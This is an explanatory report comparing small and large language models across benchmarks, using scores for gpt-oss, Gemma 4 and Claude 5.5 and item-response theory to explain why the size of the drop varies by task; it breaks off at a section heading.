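# Why small language models lose more on some tasks than on others

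## What counts as a small model and what counts as a drop

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. A small language model has far fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, than the strongest models of its generation. Small models are cheap to run and can fit on a laptop or a phone, so developers work hard to make them match large ones, and on several well-known tests they nearly do. On other tests the same small models score far below their larger relatives. A larger relative is a bigger model from the same developer and generation, or the full model that someone compressed to get the small one. A small model can score two points lower than its larger relative on one exam and only half as high on another, so a user who looked only at the first exam could miss the larger drop.

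### Parameters, layers and width

Models read and write text in tokens, which are common sequences of characters: a short word, a piece of a long one, a comma. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, count the parameters of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is a very old model by now, but the arithmetic fits in a paragraph. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token enters the model as a list of 768 numbers, and 768 is the model's width. The list then passes through 12 layers, each of which mixes in information from the earlier tokens and transforms the result. With V for the vocabulary, P for the longest prompt the model accepts (1,024 tokens), E for the width and L for the number of layers, the total is

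W = E(V + P) + L(12E² + 13E) + 2E = 124,439,808

About 39 million of these parameters are in the tables that turn tokens and positions into numbers, and 85 million are in the layers. Doubling the number of layers would double the 85 million, while doubling the width would roughly quadruple it. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore have quite different depths and widths, and they may fail on different questions.

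GPT-2 is a dense model, meaning that every layer applies all its parameters to every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, 2026). Such a model has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the smaller number that are active for any one token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists both sizes for two models. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters in total and 3.6 billion active, with 4 of 32 experts active in each layer. The larger has 116.8 billion in total and 5.1 billion active, with 4 of 128 experts active. The larger model is therefore 5.6 times as big by total parameters but only 1.4 times as big by active parameters.

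Whether the active or total parameter count matters depends on the purpose. The active count determines how much computation each token takes, and the total determines how much memory the model needs and, plausibly, how much it can store. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) gives the example of two of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models. Both use about 4 billion parameters per token, but one has 26 billion in total, so the paper predicts nearly equal speed and very unequal knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) offers an indirect comparison of the two counts, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, in this case to detect truth. The probe on the 26-billion mixture had an error of 0.071, where a dense Gemma 4 model would give 0.056 at the same total size and 0.131 at 4 billion. By this measure, the mixture is closer to its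 total size than to its active size. Only two of the paper's five mixtures had dense relatives to compare with, so this is a rule of thumb at best.

Even a dense model's size can be ambiguous. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 4.5 billion of one model's 8 billion parameters as "effective", because much of the rest is lookup tables attached to the layers.

There is no agreed upper limit for a "small" model. *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) mentions definitions that stop at one billion parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of models inside a phone app, sets the limit at 3 billion, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets it at about 20 billion. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) goes up to about 30 billion and also includes larger models that have been compressed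 to run on similar resources. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) uses the word for a model with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, which is small only compared with the 975-billion-parameter model in the same family. In this report, a small model mostly means one with under about 20 billion total parameters. For comparison, the largest open models listed in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* have up to 1.6 trillion.

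Size predicts little about performance when the models come from different developers. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion total and 2.77 billion active parameters, scores 11 on a composite index, according to Artificial Analysis' December 2026 article on the model. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B has about eleven times as many active parameters but scores 6. Measuring the effect of size alone requires comparing related models, and which kind of related model to use depends on how the developer made the small one.

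### Four ways to make a small model

The simplest way to make a small model is to train it from scratch, starting from random numbers. If a developer trains several sizes with one recipe, the comparison between them is fairly clean. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five models built for this purpose, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with the same architecture and the same three training stages. But the larger models are also trained on more text, from 423 billion tokens of pretraining for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest, so a gap between those two reflects about twelve times the text as well as ten times the parameters.

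Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. These outputs may be the teacher's written answers or the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. Either way, the student's scores depend on both what the small network can hold and what the teacher's outputs covered. The student may also come from a different model family than the teacher. DeepSeek, for example, distilled its 671-billion-parameter R1 into models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that other companies had already trained. If one of these students scores lower than R1, the cause could be its original weights or its training on R1's outputs.

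Pruning removes weights from a model that already works. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduced the design of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 8 billion parameters to about 4.5 billion in several ways. Depth pruning kept 16 of the 32 layers. Width pruning kept all 32 but narrowed them, from 4,096 numbers per token to 3,072 in one version. Sparse pruning kept the model's shape but set half of the individual weights to zero. Right after pruning, the small model differs from the original only in what was removed, so the removal accounts for the entire drop.

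Developers then usually retrain the pruned model, which complicates the comparison. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed half its layers and retrained it on another 50 billion. It averaged 64.4% over eight tests. The same 4.5-billion-parameter architecture averaged 60.7% when trained from scratch on only those 50 billion tokens, and 66.2% when trained on all 250 billion. So this coarse kind of pruning beat training from scratch when data was short, but did worse when the small model could train on all the data. After enough retraining, a depth-pruned model looks a lot like one trained from scratch.

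Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits without changing the number of parameters. Stoltz and colleagues calculate that GPT-2's 124 million parameters take up 0.496 gigabytes at 32 bits each and 0.124 at 8 bits. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 shrinks from 24 gigabytes to 7.65. When the rounding happens after training, this is the most closely controlled of the four comparisons, because the two models share their training and differ only in precision. A researcher can go through a test question by question and look for flips, answers that change between right and wrong. The comparison is less controlled if training continues with the rounding in place. OpenAI did the last phase of gpt-oss training with the experts' weights at 4.25 bits each, so the rounded model is the final one and has no full-precision original.

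Real models often combine these methods. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral pruned a 24-billion-parameter parent model to 14 billion, distilled the parent into the smaller model, then pruned that model again to 8 billion and later 3 billion. When the 3-billion model does badly on a task, its score alone doesn't show which step was responsible.

### What a benchmark score contains

A benchmark is a set of inputs with the desired outputs and a rule for scoring. The usual score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. The scoring rule can make a gap between models appear or vanish. Srivastava and colleagues tried several rules on 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, with SmolLM2 at 1.7 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 at 8 billion. Human graders counted 43 correct answers for the first model and 81 for the second. A widely used automatic test program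 counted 18 and 22, which shrank the gap from 38 points to 4. Such programs look for answers in a fixed format and can miss correct answers written differently. Srivastava and colleagues observe that smaller models have more trouble with strict formats, though in this case the larger model lost more points.

On multiple-choice tests, guessing contributes too. With four options a model that knows nothing gets about 25%, and with two options 50%. This floor is the chance level, and the standard correction for it is

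adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect paper. *MuseBench* (2026) uses it because its questions vary in their number of options, and Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced the same kind of rescaling for a public ranking of open models. The chance level itself needs checking. MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, nominally offers ten options per question, but a forum user, ekurtic, in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, noticed that only 83% of the questions do. The rest have three to nine, which puts chance a little above 10%.

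Unless scores are corrected for chance, total failure can look like partial success. Xu and colleagues removed half the layers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and tested it before any retraining. Its score fell from 74.3% to 48.5% on WinoGrande, a two-option test of everyday inference, and from 53.4% to 24.0% on the four-option science questions of ARC-Challenge. Both new scores are about what guessing would give, 50% and 25%, so neither test detects any remaining ability. Without the correction, the model would appear to have kept 65% of its WinoGrande performance and 45% of its ARC-Challenge performance.

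Scores also vary somewhat by chance, depending on which questions a benchmark includes. Xu and colleagues put the standard deviation at 0.4 points for HellaSwag, which has many questions, and 2.2 points for OpenBookQA, which has few, so a two-point drop on OpenBookQA may be noise.

Averaging over benchmarks reduces some of the noise but can hide the differences between tasks, which matter most here. In *Ministral 3*, the mean of fifteen scores fell only from 65.8 for the 24-billion-parameter parent to 65.2 for its 14-billion-parameter descendant, because a large gain on one benchmark offset losses on others. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 55.8 to 67.6. The score on MathVista, whose problems include images, fell from 51.3 to 43.6, and the score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 79.3 to 74.9.

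### Three ways to state a drop

Suppose the larger model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and the small model a share *b*. The drop is *a* − *b*, expressed in percentage points. The relative loss is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, the drop as a fraction of the larger model's score. The ratio of error rates, (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*), is how many times as often the small model is wrong as the larger one.

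These can disagree completely. The invented example below compares a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one on three tests that require written answers, so guessing adds nothing to the scores.

| Test | 70 billion | 7 billion | Points lost | Relative loss | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 92% | 6 | 6% | 4.0 |
| Middling | 70% | 50% | 20 | 29% | 1.7 |
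| Hard | 20% | 8% | 12 | 60% | 1.15 |

The middling test has the largest drop in points, and the hard test has the largest relative loss. The easy test has the largest ratio of error rates, with the small model wrong four times as often as the large one.

For real pairs of models, the size of a drop also depends on how it is measured. At the highest setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes out before it answers, the smaller gpt-oss model trails the larger by 4.7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects (85.3% against 90.0%). On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it trails by 4.0 points (10.9% against 14.9%). These drops are similar in points, but the smaller model loses 5% of the larger model's score on MMLU and 27% on Humanity's Last Exam. Its error rate is 1.5 times the larger model's on MMLU and 1.05 times on Humanity's Last Exam.

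Which of the three measures to use depends on the work. The ratio of error rates suits easy, routine work where each mistake matters. Relative loss is more informative when someone needs the occasional success on a very hard problem. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports the complement of relative loss, called retention, which is the share of the original score that remains. A pruned Llama with 4 billion parameters kept 49.2% of its parent's GSM8K score. Percentage points are the easiest to read and probably the easiest to misread, since drops measured this way shrink near both ends of the scale. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share correct divided by the share wrong, make drops on easy and hard tests comparable.

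### The question and the candidate causes

There are six possible causes for why the same reduction in size lowers scores a little on one task and a lot on another. Several of them could affect the same test.

- Tests differ in difficulty, and a single gap in ability may produce a small drop on one and a large drop on another.
- Fewer parameters may leave less room for facts, which would hurt closed-book recall, where a model has to answer from what it stored in training.
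- In a problem with many dependent steps, a slightly higher risk of error at each step may add up to a much lower chance of a correct final answer.
- A small model may be good at whatever its training data and its teacher's outputs covered, and weak elsewhere.
- Pruning and quantization may damage some abilities more than others.
- On some simple questions a small model's first and second choices may be so close that a trivial change tips the answer.

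## Where small models keep up and where they fall behind

Most of the scores that show the uneven drop come from two families of open models, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models from August 2025 and Google DeepMind's five Gemma 4 models from 2026. Within each family, the developer ran every size on the same long list of tests.

### gpt-oss: 21 billion parameters against 117 billion

The table shows OpenAI's published scores for the two models, ordered by relative loss. The models ran at high reasoning effort, except possibly on the two recall tests, PersonQA and SimpleQA, for which OpenAI didn't specify the effort in the model card.

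| Test | What the model has to do | 120b | 20b | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with tools | Solve 30 competition mathematics problems, with the option of running code | 97.9 | 98.7 | −0.8 | −1% |
| AIME 2025, no tools | Solve the same problems without running code | 92.5 | 91.7 | 0.8 | 1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real software projects | 62.4 | 60.7 | 1.7 | 3% |
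| MMLU | Pick one of four answers, across 57 subjects | 90.0 | 85.3 | 4.7 | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Pick one of four answers to graduate-level science questions | 80.1 | 71.5 | 8.6 | 11% |
| Tau-Bench Retail | Serve a simulated customer, obey the shop's rules and change orders through function calls | 67.8 | 54.8 | 13.0 | 19% |
| Aider Polyglot | Solve programming exercises in several languages by editing files | 44.4 | 34.2 | 10.2 | 23% |
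| HealthBench | Reply to realistic conversations about health | 57.6 | 42.5 | 15.1 | 26% |
| PersonQA | Recall facts about people | 29.8 | 15.5 | 14.3 | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Recall short facts on many subjects | 16.8 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 60% |
| HealthBench Hard | Reply to a more difficult subset of the health conversations | 30.0 | 10.8 | 19.2 | 64% |

The top three rows are ties for practical purposes. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a difference of 0.8 is about a quarter of a problem. SWE-bench Verified has about 500 tasks, and chance alone could easily move a score by two points. The SWE-bench tie is still surprising, because fixing a bug in an unfamiliar project looks harder than helping a customer return a pair of shoes. Yet the smaller model loses 13 points on the customer-service test and 11 on its airline version (49.2 to 38.0).

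On SimpleQA, the smaller model gives fewer than half as many right answers as the larger one and rarely declines to answer. Its hallucination rate, which OpenAI defines here as the share of all questions a model answers wrongly, is 91.4%, compared with 78.2% for the larger model. The smaller model declines to answer 2% of questions and the larger one 5%. On PersonQA, the smaller model declines more often than the larger one, on 31% of questions compared with 21%, so its readiness to guess varies between the two tests.

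The drop can vary widely within one kind of task, such as health conversations. On a subset where several physicians had agreed on what a good reply contains, the smaller model scores 8% lower than the larger one (82.6 compared with 89.9). It scores 26% lower on the full set and 64% lower on the hard subset.

The two models also differ in how much training they received. The larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the smaller one took almost ten times fewer. OpenAI attributes the gap on GPQA to the smaller model's size and the strength in mathematics to very long written reasoning, but the model card contains no experiment that separates the effect of size from that of training.

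### The same exam in other languages

MMMLU is MMLU professionally translated into 14 other languages. The questions stay the same, so the French and Yoruba versions require the same facts. The last column shows the relative loss after correcting both scores for guessing, with chance at 25%.

| Language | 120b | 20b | Points lost | Relative loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (MMLU) | 90.0 | 85.3 | 4.7 | 7% |
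| French | 84.6 | 80.2 | 4.4 | 7% |
| Hindi | 82.2 | 78.8 | 3.4 | 6% |
| Arabic | 82.7 | 76.3 | 6.4 | 11% |
| Swahili | 72.3 | 60.7 | 11.6 | 25% |
| Yoruba | 62.4 | 50.1 | 12.3 | 33% |

The smaller model loses about as much in French as in English, but in Yoruba it loses a third of the larger model's above-chance performance. Both models do worse on the Yoruba version, which explains some of this loss but not all of it. In log-odds, after the same correction for guessing, the drop is 0.33 for French, 0.46 for English, 0.63 for Swahili and 0.68 for Yoruba.

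Swahili and Yoruba, the two languages on which the larger model is weakest, have by far the largest drops, and no other language loses more than 6.4 points. Large drops are not common to all languages outside Western Europe, since Hindi has the smallest drop of all 14 languages and Bengali the next smallest (80.9 to 77.1). The averages over the 14 languages, 81.3 for the larger model and 75.7 for the smaller, do not show these differences.

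### Gemma 4: five sizes on the same tests

Gemma 4 extends the comparison to smaller models. The 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 4 billion active parameters, and the other four are dense. The E4B and E2B have 4.5 and 2.3 billion effective parameters. The scores come from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, except on the two long-text tests marked with an asterisk.

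| Test | 31B | 26B-A4B | 12B | E4B | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 98.9 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 94.6 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens* | 96.8 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| MMMLU | 88.4 | 86.3 | 83.4 | 76.6 | 67.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.2 | 82.6 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 60.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.0 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 58.6 | 43.4 |
| IFBench | 76.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 38.0 |
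| AIME 2026, no tools | 89.2 | 88.3 | 77.5 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| Tau2 airline | 75.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 52.0 | 31.0 |
| Tau2 retail | 86.4 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 67.1 | 34.6 |
| Big Bench Extra Hard | 74.4 | 64.8 | 53.0 | 33.1 | 21.9 |
| MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens | 66.4 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 25.4 | 19.1 |
| Tau2 telecom | 69.3 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 19.7 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 36.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| GraphWalks* | 82.3 | 72.6 | 71.0 | 50.9 | 4.1 |
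| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 8.7 | 5.2 | – | – |

The top two models, the 31B and the 26B-A4B, score within a point or so of each other on half of this table: AIME, IFEval and two of the three customer-service tests. Their ratings are also close on Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous replies and pick the better one. In June 2026 the 31B was rated 1451 and the 26B-A4B 1438, so visitors would prefer the 31B about 52% of the time.

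The 26B-A4B falls much further behind on the other half of the table. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions written by experts, it loses 55% of the 31B's score. On Terminal Bench Hard, where a model must complete a realistic job by typing commands into a computer, it loses 61%.

The three Tau2 tests are similar, so the telecom result is odd. In all of them, the model acts as a service agent with a rulebook and a set of functions. In the retail and airline versions, the agent does the work itself. In the telecom version, the customer also has things to operate, such as phone settings, so the agent has to work out what is wrong and talk the customer through the repair. With that one change, the loss from the 31B to the 26B-A4B rises from 1% in retail to 38% in telecom.

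#### Following instructions

IFEval and IFBench look even more alike. Both give the model instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. IFBench uses less familiar constraints to test whether the skill generalizes. The E2B scores 4% lower than the 31B on IFEval but only half as high on IFBench. Even on IFEval, the E2B breaks the instructions about five times as often as the 31B, in 5.4% of cases compared with 1.1%.

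I would expect most people who deploy a small model to have seen the IFEval number and not the IFBench one.

#### Reading long texts

The drop also depends on how much text the model has to search and what it has to do with that text. In RULER, the model has to retrieve items hidden in a long prompt. The 26B-A4B does slightly better than the 31B at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 it scores 89.8 against the 31B's 96.4. In MRCR, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model has to give the reply to a particular one. The 26B-A4B scores a third lower than the 31B on this test. In GraphWalks, the prompt lists the connections of a network, and the model has to trace paths through it. The E2B almost completely fails, scoring 4.1 against the E4B's 50.9, though it gets 83.0 on RULER at 32,000 tokens.

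#### Writing programs

LiveCodeBench and Codeforces both use problems from programming contests. On LiveCodeBench, the 26B-A4B is 2.9 percentage points behind the 31B. On Codeforces, which is scored by Elo rating, the 31B gets 2150 and the 26B-A4B gets 1718. A gap that size usually means the 31B would finish ahead in about 92% of pairings. The two results may differ more because one is a percentage and the other a rating than because of the models themselves, but a reader who saw only one of them would get a very different impression of the smaller model.

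#### Size does not always set the order

The 12B beats the 26B-A4B on Terminal Bench Hard, Tau2 telecom and IFBench, with less than half the total parameters but about three times as many active ones. It also has more layers. Google DeepMind lists 60 for the 31B, 48 for the 12B and 30 for the 26B-A4B, which is the second-largest of the five models but the shallowest. Having fewer active parameters or fewer layers could explain why the 26B-A4B does worse on these tests but beats the 12B by 11 points on AIME. The published scores aren't enough to tell which.

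At the bottom of the range, the E2B scores slightly higher than the E4B on telecom, 19.7 to 18.4. I wouldn't draw a conclusion from that gap, because Google DeepMind's own publications differ by about three times as much on the same models. Its model card gives averages across the three Tau2 tests of 42.2 for the E4B and 24.5 for the E2B, while the separate scores in its technical report average 45.8 and 28.4.

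Gemma 3 27B is one generation older than the E2B and has more than ten times its effective parameters, so comparing the two shows which losses a newer recipe has made up. The E2B scores higher on AIME 2026 (37.5 to 20.8), LiveCodeBench (44.0 to 29.1) and Tau2 retail (34.6 to 6.6), helped by written reasoning, which the older model doesn't do. The older model still scores higher on the two broad exams, MMLU-Pro (67.6 to 60.0) and MMMLU (70.7 to 67.4), and much higher on GraphWalks (32.8 to 4.1).

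### Language skills, stored facts and facts in the prompt

Developers don't choose their benchmarks to diagnose small models, and most of those benchmarks test several abilities at once. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tried to measure three abilities separately. They tested 23 models from seven families, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, and gave them no worked examples.

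Five tests measured language skills. In one, the models judged whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Another contrasted a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and in the other three the models judged whether two sentences agree in meaning or whether one follows from the other. To test their use of facts in the prompt, the models mostly read a passage and answered a question about it or filled in a missing word. To test stored facts, the models answered trivia questions with no passage, as well as questions that invite a popular misconception.

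The researchers then split the models at the median size, about 6 billion parameters. In relative terms, the larger half scored 39.5% higher on stored facts, 18.3% higher on language skills and 8.5% higher on facts in the prompt. A regression showed a similar pattern, with a tenfold increase in size associated with about 14 more points on stored facts and 7 on language skills.

Within these averages, grammar scores hardly depend on model size. The smallest model, with 135 million parameters, picks the grammatical sentence 79.1% of the time, and the largest, with 32.8 billion, does so 82.9% of the time. On the three tests of sentence meaning, the smaller half of the models averages 53.5% and the larger half 68.6%, so these tests account for nearly all of the gap in language skills. The gap on trivia questions alone is much wider than 39.5%, because the misconception questions lower that figure.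 The smaller half averages 30% on trivia and the larger half 54%. Within a single family, OLMo-2, going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters barely changes the grammar score (82.2% to 81.2%) but nearly doubles the trivia score (37.6% to 73.6%).

The figure of 8.5% for facts in the prompt is probably too low. In MultiRC, one of its five tests, the model must judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a paragraph is right. The 32.8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 13.8%, and the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored 39.6%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so 13.8% suggests that the large model usually answered correctly and the scoring reversed the labels. Without MultiRC, the gap between the two halves rises to about 15%, close to the gap for language skills. Stored facts still show by far the largest difference, and that result looks solid.

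When Collado-Montañez and colleagues compared the largest quarter of the models with the middle group, none of the three differences was statistically significant, though the difference in stored facts came close (p = 0.078). They conclude that language skills level off at around 5 to 7 billion parameters. I'd treat that range as a rough guess, because the sample is small and the models come from many different developers.

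### The Claude models of autumn 2026

Newer models have made most of the absolute scores above look dated, so it's worth checking whether the unevenness persists. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which it calls a small model, in October. It doesn't publish parameter counts, so Haiku may well be larger than the other small models here, and outsiders can't tell how much smaller it is than Sonnet.

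雷峰网's *Claude Haiku 5.5 降本背后*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, sets Anthropic's figures for the two models side by side.

| Test | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 (programming) | 52.1 | 46.4 | 5.7 | 11% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer through its screen) | 83.9 | 72.4 | 11.5 | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (multi-step jobs on the command line) | 70.6 | 39.2 | 31.4 | 44% |

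The pattern holds, at least on these three tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal Bench Hard, which appears in the Gemma table, are versions of the same kind of test, and in both families the smaller model does far worse on it than on other programming work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) reports ratings of 1620 for Haiku and 1840 for Sonnet on GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations. If this is the usual Elo scale, Sonnet's work would beat Haiku's in about 78% of comparisons. The scores fit Anthropic's recommendation to use Haiku for summaries, database queries and classification, and as a helper to a larger model on coding projects.

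A new generation can matter more than size. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), the previous Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, scored 10.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Haiku 5.5 scores almost four times that, even though this is the test on which it trails its contemporary most.

### A test in which the smaller gpt-oss model won

*Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) contradicts the gpt-oss table. Bi, Chen and colleagues ran eight open models on ten benchmarks and reported that the 20b beat the 120b on MMLU, 69% to 66%, and on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 73% to 71%. The smaller model leads on all ten benchmarks in their summary table. They suggest that the larger model may route tokens to its experts inefficiently, or that OpenAI trained it badly.

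I don't think the result supports this. According to the summary table's caption, the scores are averages of the researchers' own measurements and published results, and the text gives other numbers. In the text, the 120b beats the 20b on HumanEval (87% to 73%), arithmetic word problems, finance, law and everyday physics. The two models tie on medicine and on summarizing dialogue. The 20b keeps its lead on MMLU, on science questions (87% to 82%) and on a Chinese exam, where both models do badly (28% to 20%).

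The settings are also a problem. Bi and colleagues capped answers at 2,000 tokens, with some adjustment by task, but at high reasoning effort the 20b writes more than 20,000 tokens for an average AIME problem. They also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse any token it has already written and so can disturb long reasoning. They don't state a reasoning effort, but their gpt-oss answers averaged only about 200 tokens, so the models probably did little reasoning. Even for models that reason little, both MMLU scores are much too low. OpenAI measured 85.9% for the 120b and 80.4% for the 20b at the lowest effort setting.

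Another model in the same evaluation, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, got 99% on MMLU and 0% on three other tests. The researchers attribute the zeros to its safety filters. A fault in the test set-up seems at least as likely, and it could have affected the gpt-oss models too. The evaluation does establish that a careless configuration can erase a larger model's advantage.

### Sorting the tasks by size of drop

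The next table sorts the tests by relative loss for three pairs of models: gpt-oss 120b and 20b, Gemma 4 31B and 26B-A4B, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

| Relative loss | gpt-oss | Gemma 4 | Claude 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | AIME, SWE-bench Verified | IFEval, AIME, Tau2 retail and airline, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench | – |
| 5% to 30% | MMLU, GPQA Diamond, Tau-Bench, Aider Polyglot, HealthBench, Humanity's Last Exam | IFBench, Big Bench Extra Hard, GraphWalks | FrontierCode, OSWorld |
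| Over 30% | PersonQA, SimpleQA, HealthBench Hard | MRCR, Tau2 telecom, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal Bench Hard | Terminal-Bench |

The top row includes competition mathematics and following familiar, checkable instructions. Broad exams are near the boundary between the top and middle rows. Many of the tasks in the bottom row require recalling obscure facts or working for a long time in an environment that keeps changing.

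Several results don't fit this grouping. AIME belongs in the top row only for these pairs, since the E2B loses 58% of the 31B's score on it. The smaller gpt-oss model loses 19% on retail customer service and the 26B-A4B loses 1%, though on different versions of the test. On Humanity's Last Exam they lose 27% and 55%, respectively. Programming tests appear in every row, and neither length nor difficulty explains their placement, since SWE-bench Verified is long and hard and the smaller gpt-oss model loses almost nothing on it. The largest relative loss in the gpt-oss table is on HealthBench Hard, which is neither a simple test of recall nor a task requiring a long chain of actions.

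## How test difficulty turns one gap into many different ones

One possible explanation for the unequal drops, and the simplest, is that a small model is a little weaker than its larger relative at everything, by about the same amount, and that the resulting difference in scores depends on how hard the test is. Both models get nearly every question right on an easy test and nearly every question wrong on a very hard one, so their scores are close. The small model scores much lower only on tests of intermediate difficulty.

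### The item-response formula

Exam designers have a formula for this, from a field known as item response theory. It gives the probability P that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Each test-taker has one number for ability, and each question has one number for difficulty, on the same scale. If the two are equal and guessing is impossible, the probability of a correct answer, P, is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as ability passes the difficulty. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) defines the guessing parameter, c, as the chance that someone correctly answers a question that is much too hard for them.

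Suppose two models have abilities of 2 and 1, guessing never helps (c = 0) and a = 1.

| Difficulty | Ability 2 | Ability 1 | Points lost | Relative loss | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 3 | 3% | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24 | 39% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1 | 63% | 1.01 |

The gap in ability is 1 in every row, yet all three measures of the drop change with the difficulty of the question.

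A ceiling effect occurs when both models score close to the maximum, and a floor effect when both score close to the minimum. Guessing lifts the floor above 0%, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that mistakes in a benchmark can keep the ceiling below 100%. Guessing also shrinks the drop in score on questions between these extremes. If c, the chance of guessing correctly, is 25%, as on a four-option test, the two models would score 71.7% and 53.3% on the middle question, 18 points apart instead of 24.

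Comparing two models by their log-odds of a correct answer removes the effect of difficulty when c is 0. Each model's log-odds are then a(ability − difficulty), so subtracting the weaker model's log-odds from the stronger one's cancels the difficulty and leaves a times the gap in ability. This difference, or shift, is 1 in every row of the table. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of scores (stronger to weaker) plus the logarithm of the ratio of error rates (weaker to stronger). On an easy test nearly all of the shift comes from the ratio of error rates, and on a hard test nearly all of it comes from the ratio of scores.

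### Gemma 4 in log-odds

The smallest Gemma 4 model, the E2B, scores 4 points below the 31B on IFEval and 38 points below it on IFBench. In log-odds, both drops are about 1.64. IFBench's greater difficulty is therefore enough to explain the larger gap in points, even if the small model has no special trouble with unfamiliar instructions.

The next table gives the shift from the 31B to the E2B on a wider set of tests. We calculated the shifts in this section from the developers' published percentages, without correcting for guessing unless stated.

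| Test | Points lost | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 22 | 1.0 |
| MMMLU | 21 | 1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36 | 1.6 |
| IFEval | 4 | 1.6 |
| IFBench | 38 | 1.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41 | 1.9 |
| Big Bench Extra Hard | 53 | 2.3 |
| Tau2 retail | 52 | 2.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 52 | 2.6 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 33 | 2.9 |
| GraphWalks | 78 | 4.7 |

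The numbers in the last column vary, but less than those in the points column, where IFEval is far from all the other tests. If one gap explained everything and every test were equally steep, the last column would hold the same number in every row.

Some of the remaining spread is noise. Correcting for guessing raises the MMMLU shift only to 1.4, but it raises the GPQA Diamond shift from 1.9 to 2.5. Log-odds also stretch both ends of the scale, so a small change in a score near 0% or 100% can change the shift a lot. The IFEval shift would be 2.2 if the 31B had scored 99.4% instead of 98.9%, so its match with IFBench to two decimals is partly luck. The Terminal Bench Hard shift would be 2.4 if the E2B had scored 5% instead of 3%. AIME has only 30 problems, which gives its shift a standard error of roughly 0.7 if the two models' mistakes are independent.

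The gap on GraphWalks is too large for test difficulty to explain. The E2B is much worse at tracing paths through a long list of connections than its slightly lower general ability would predict.

### One shift for gpt-oss

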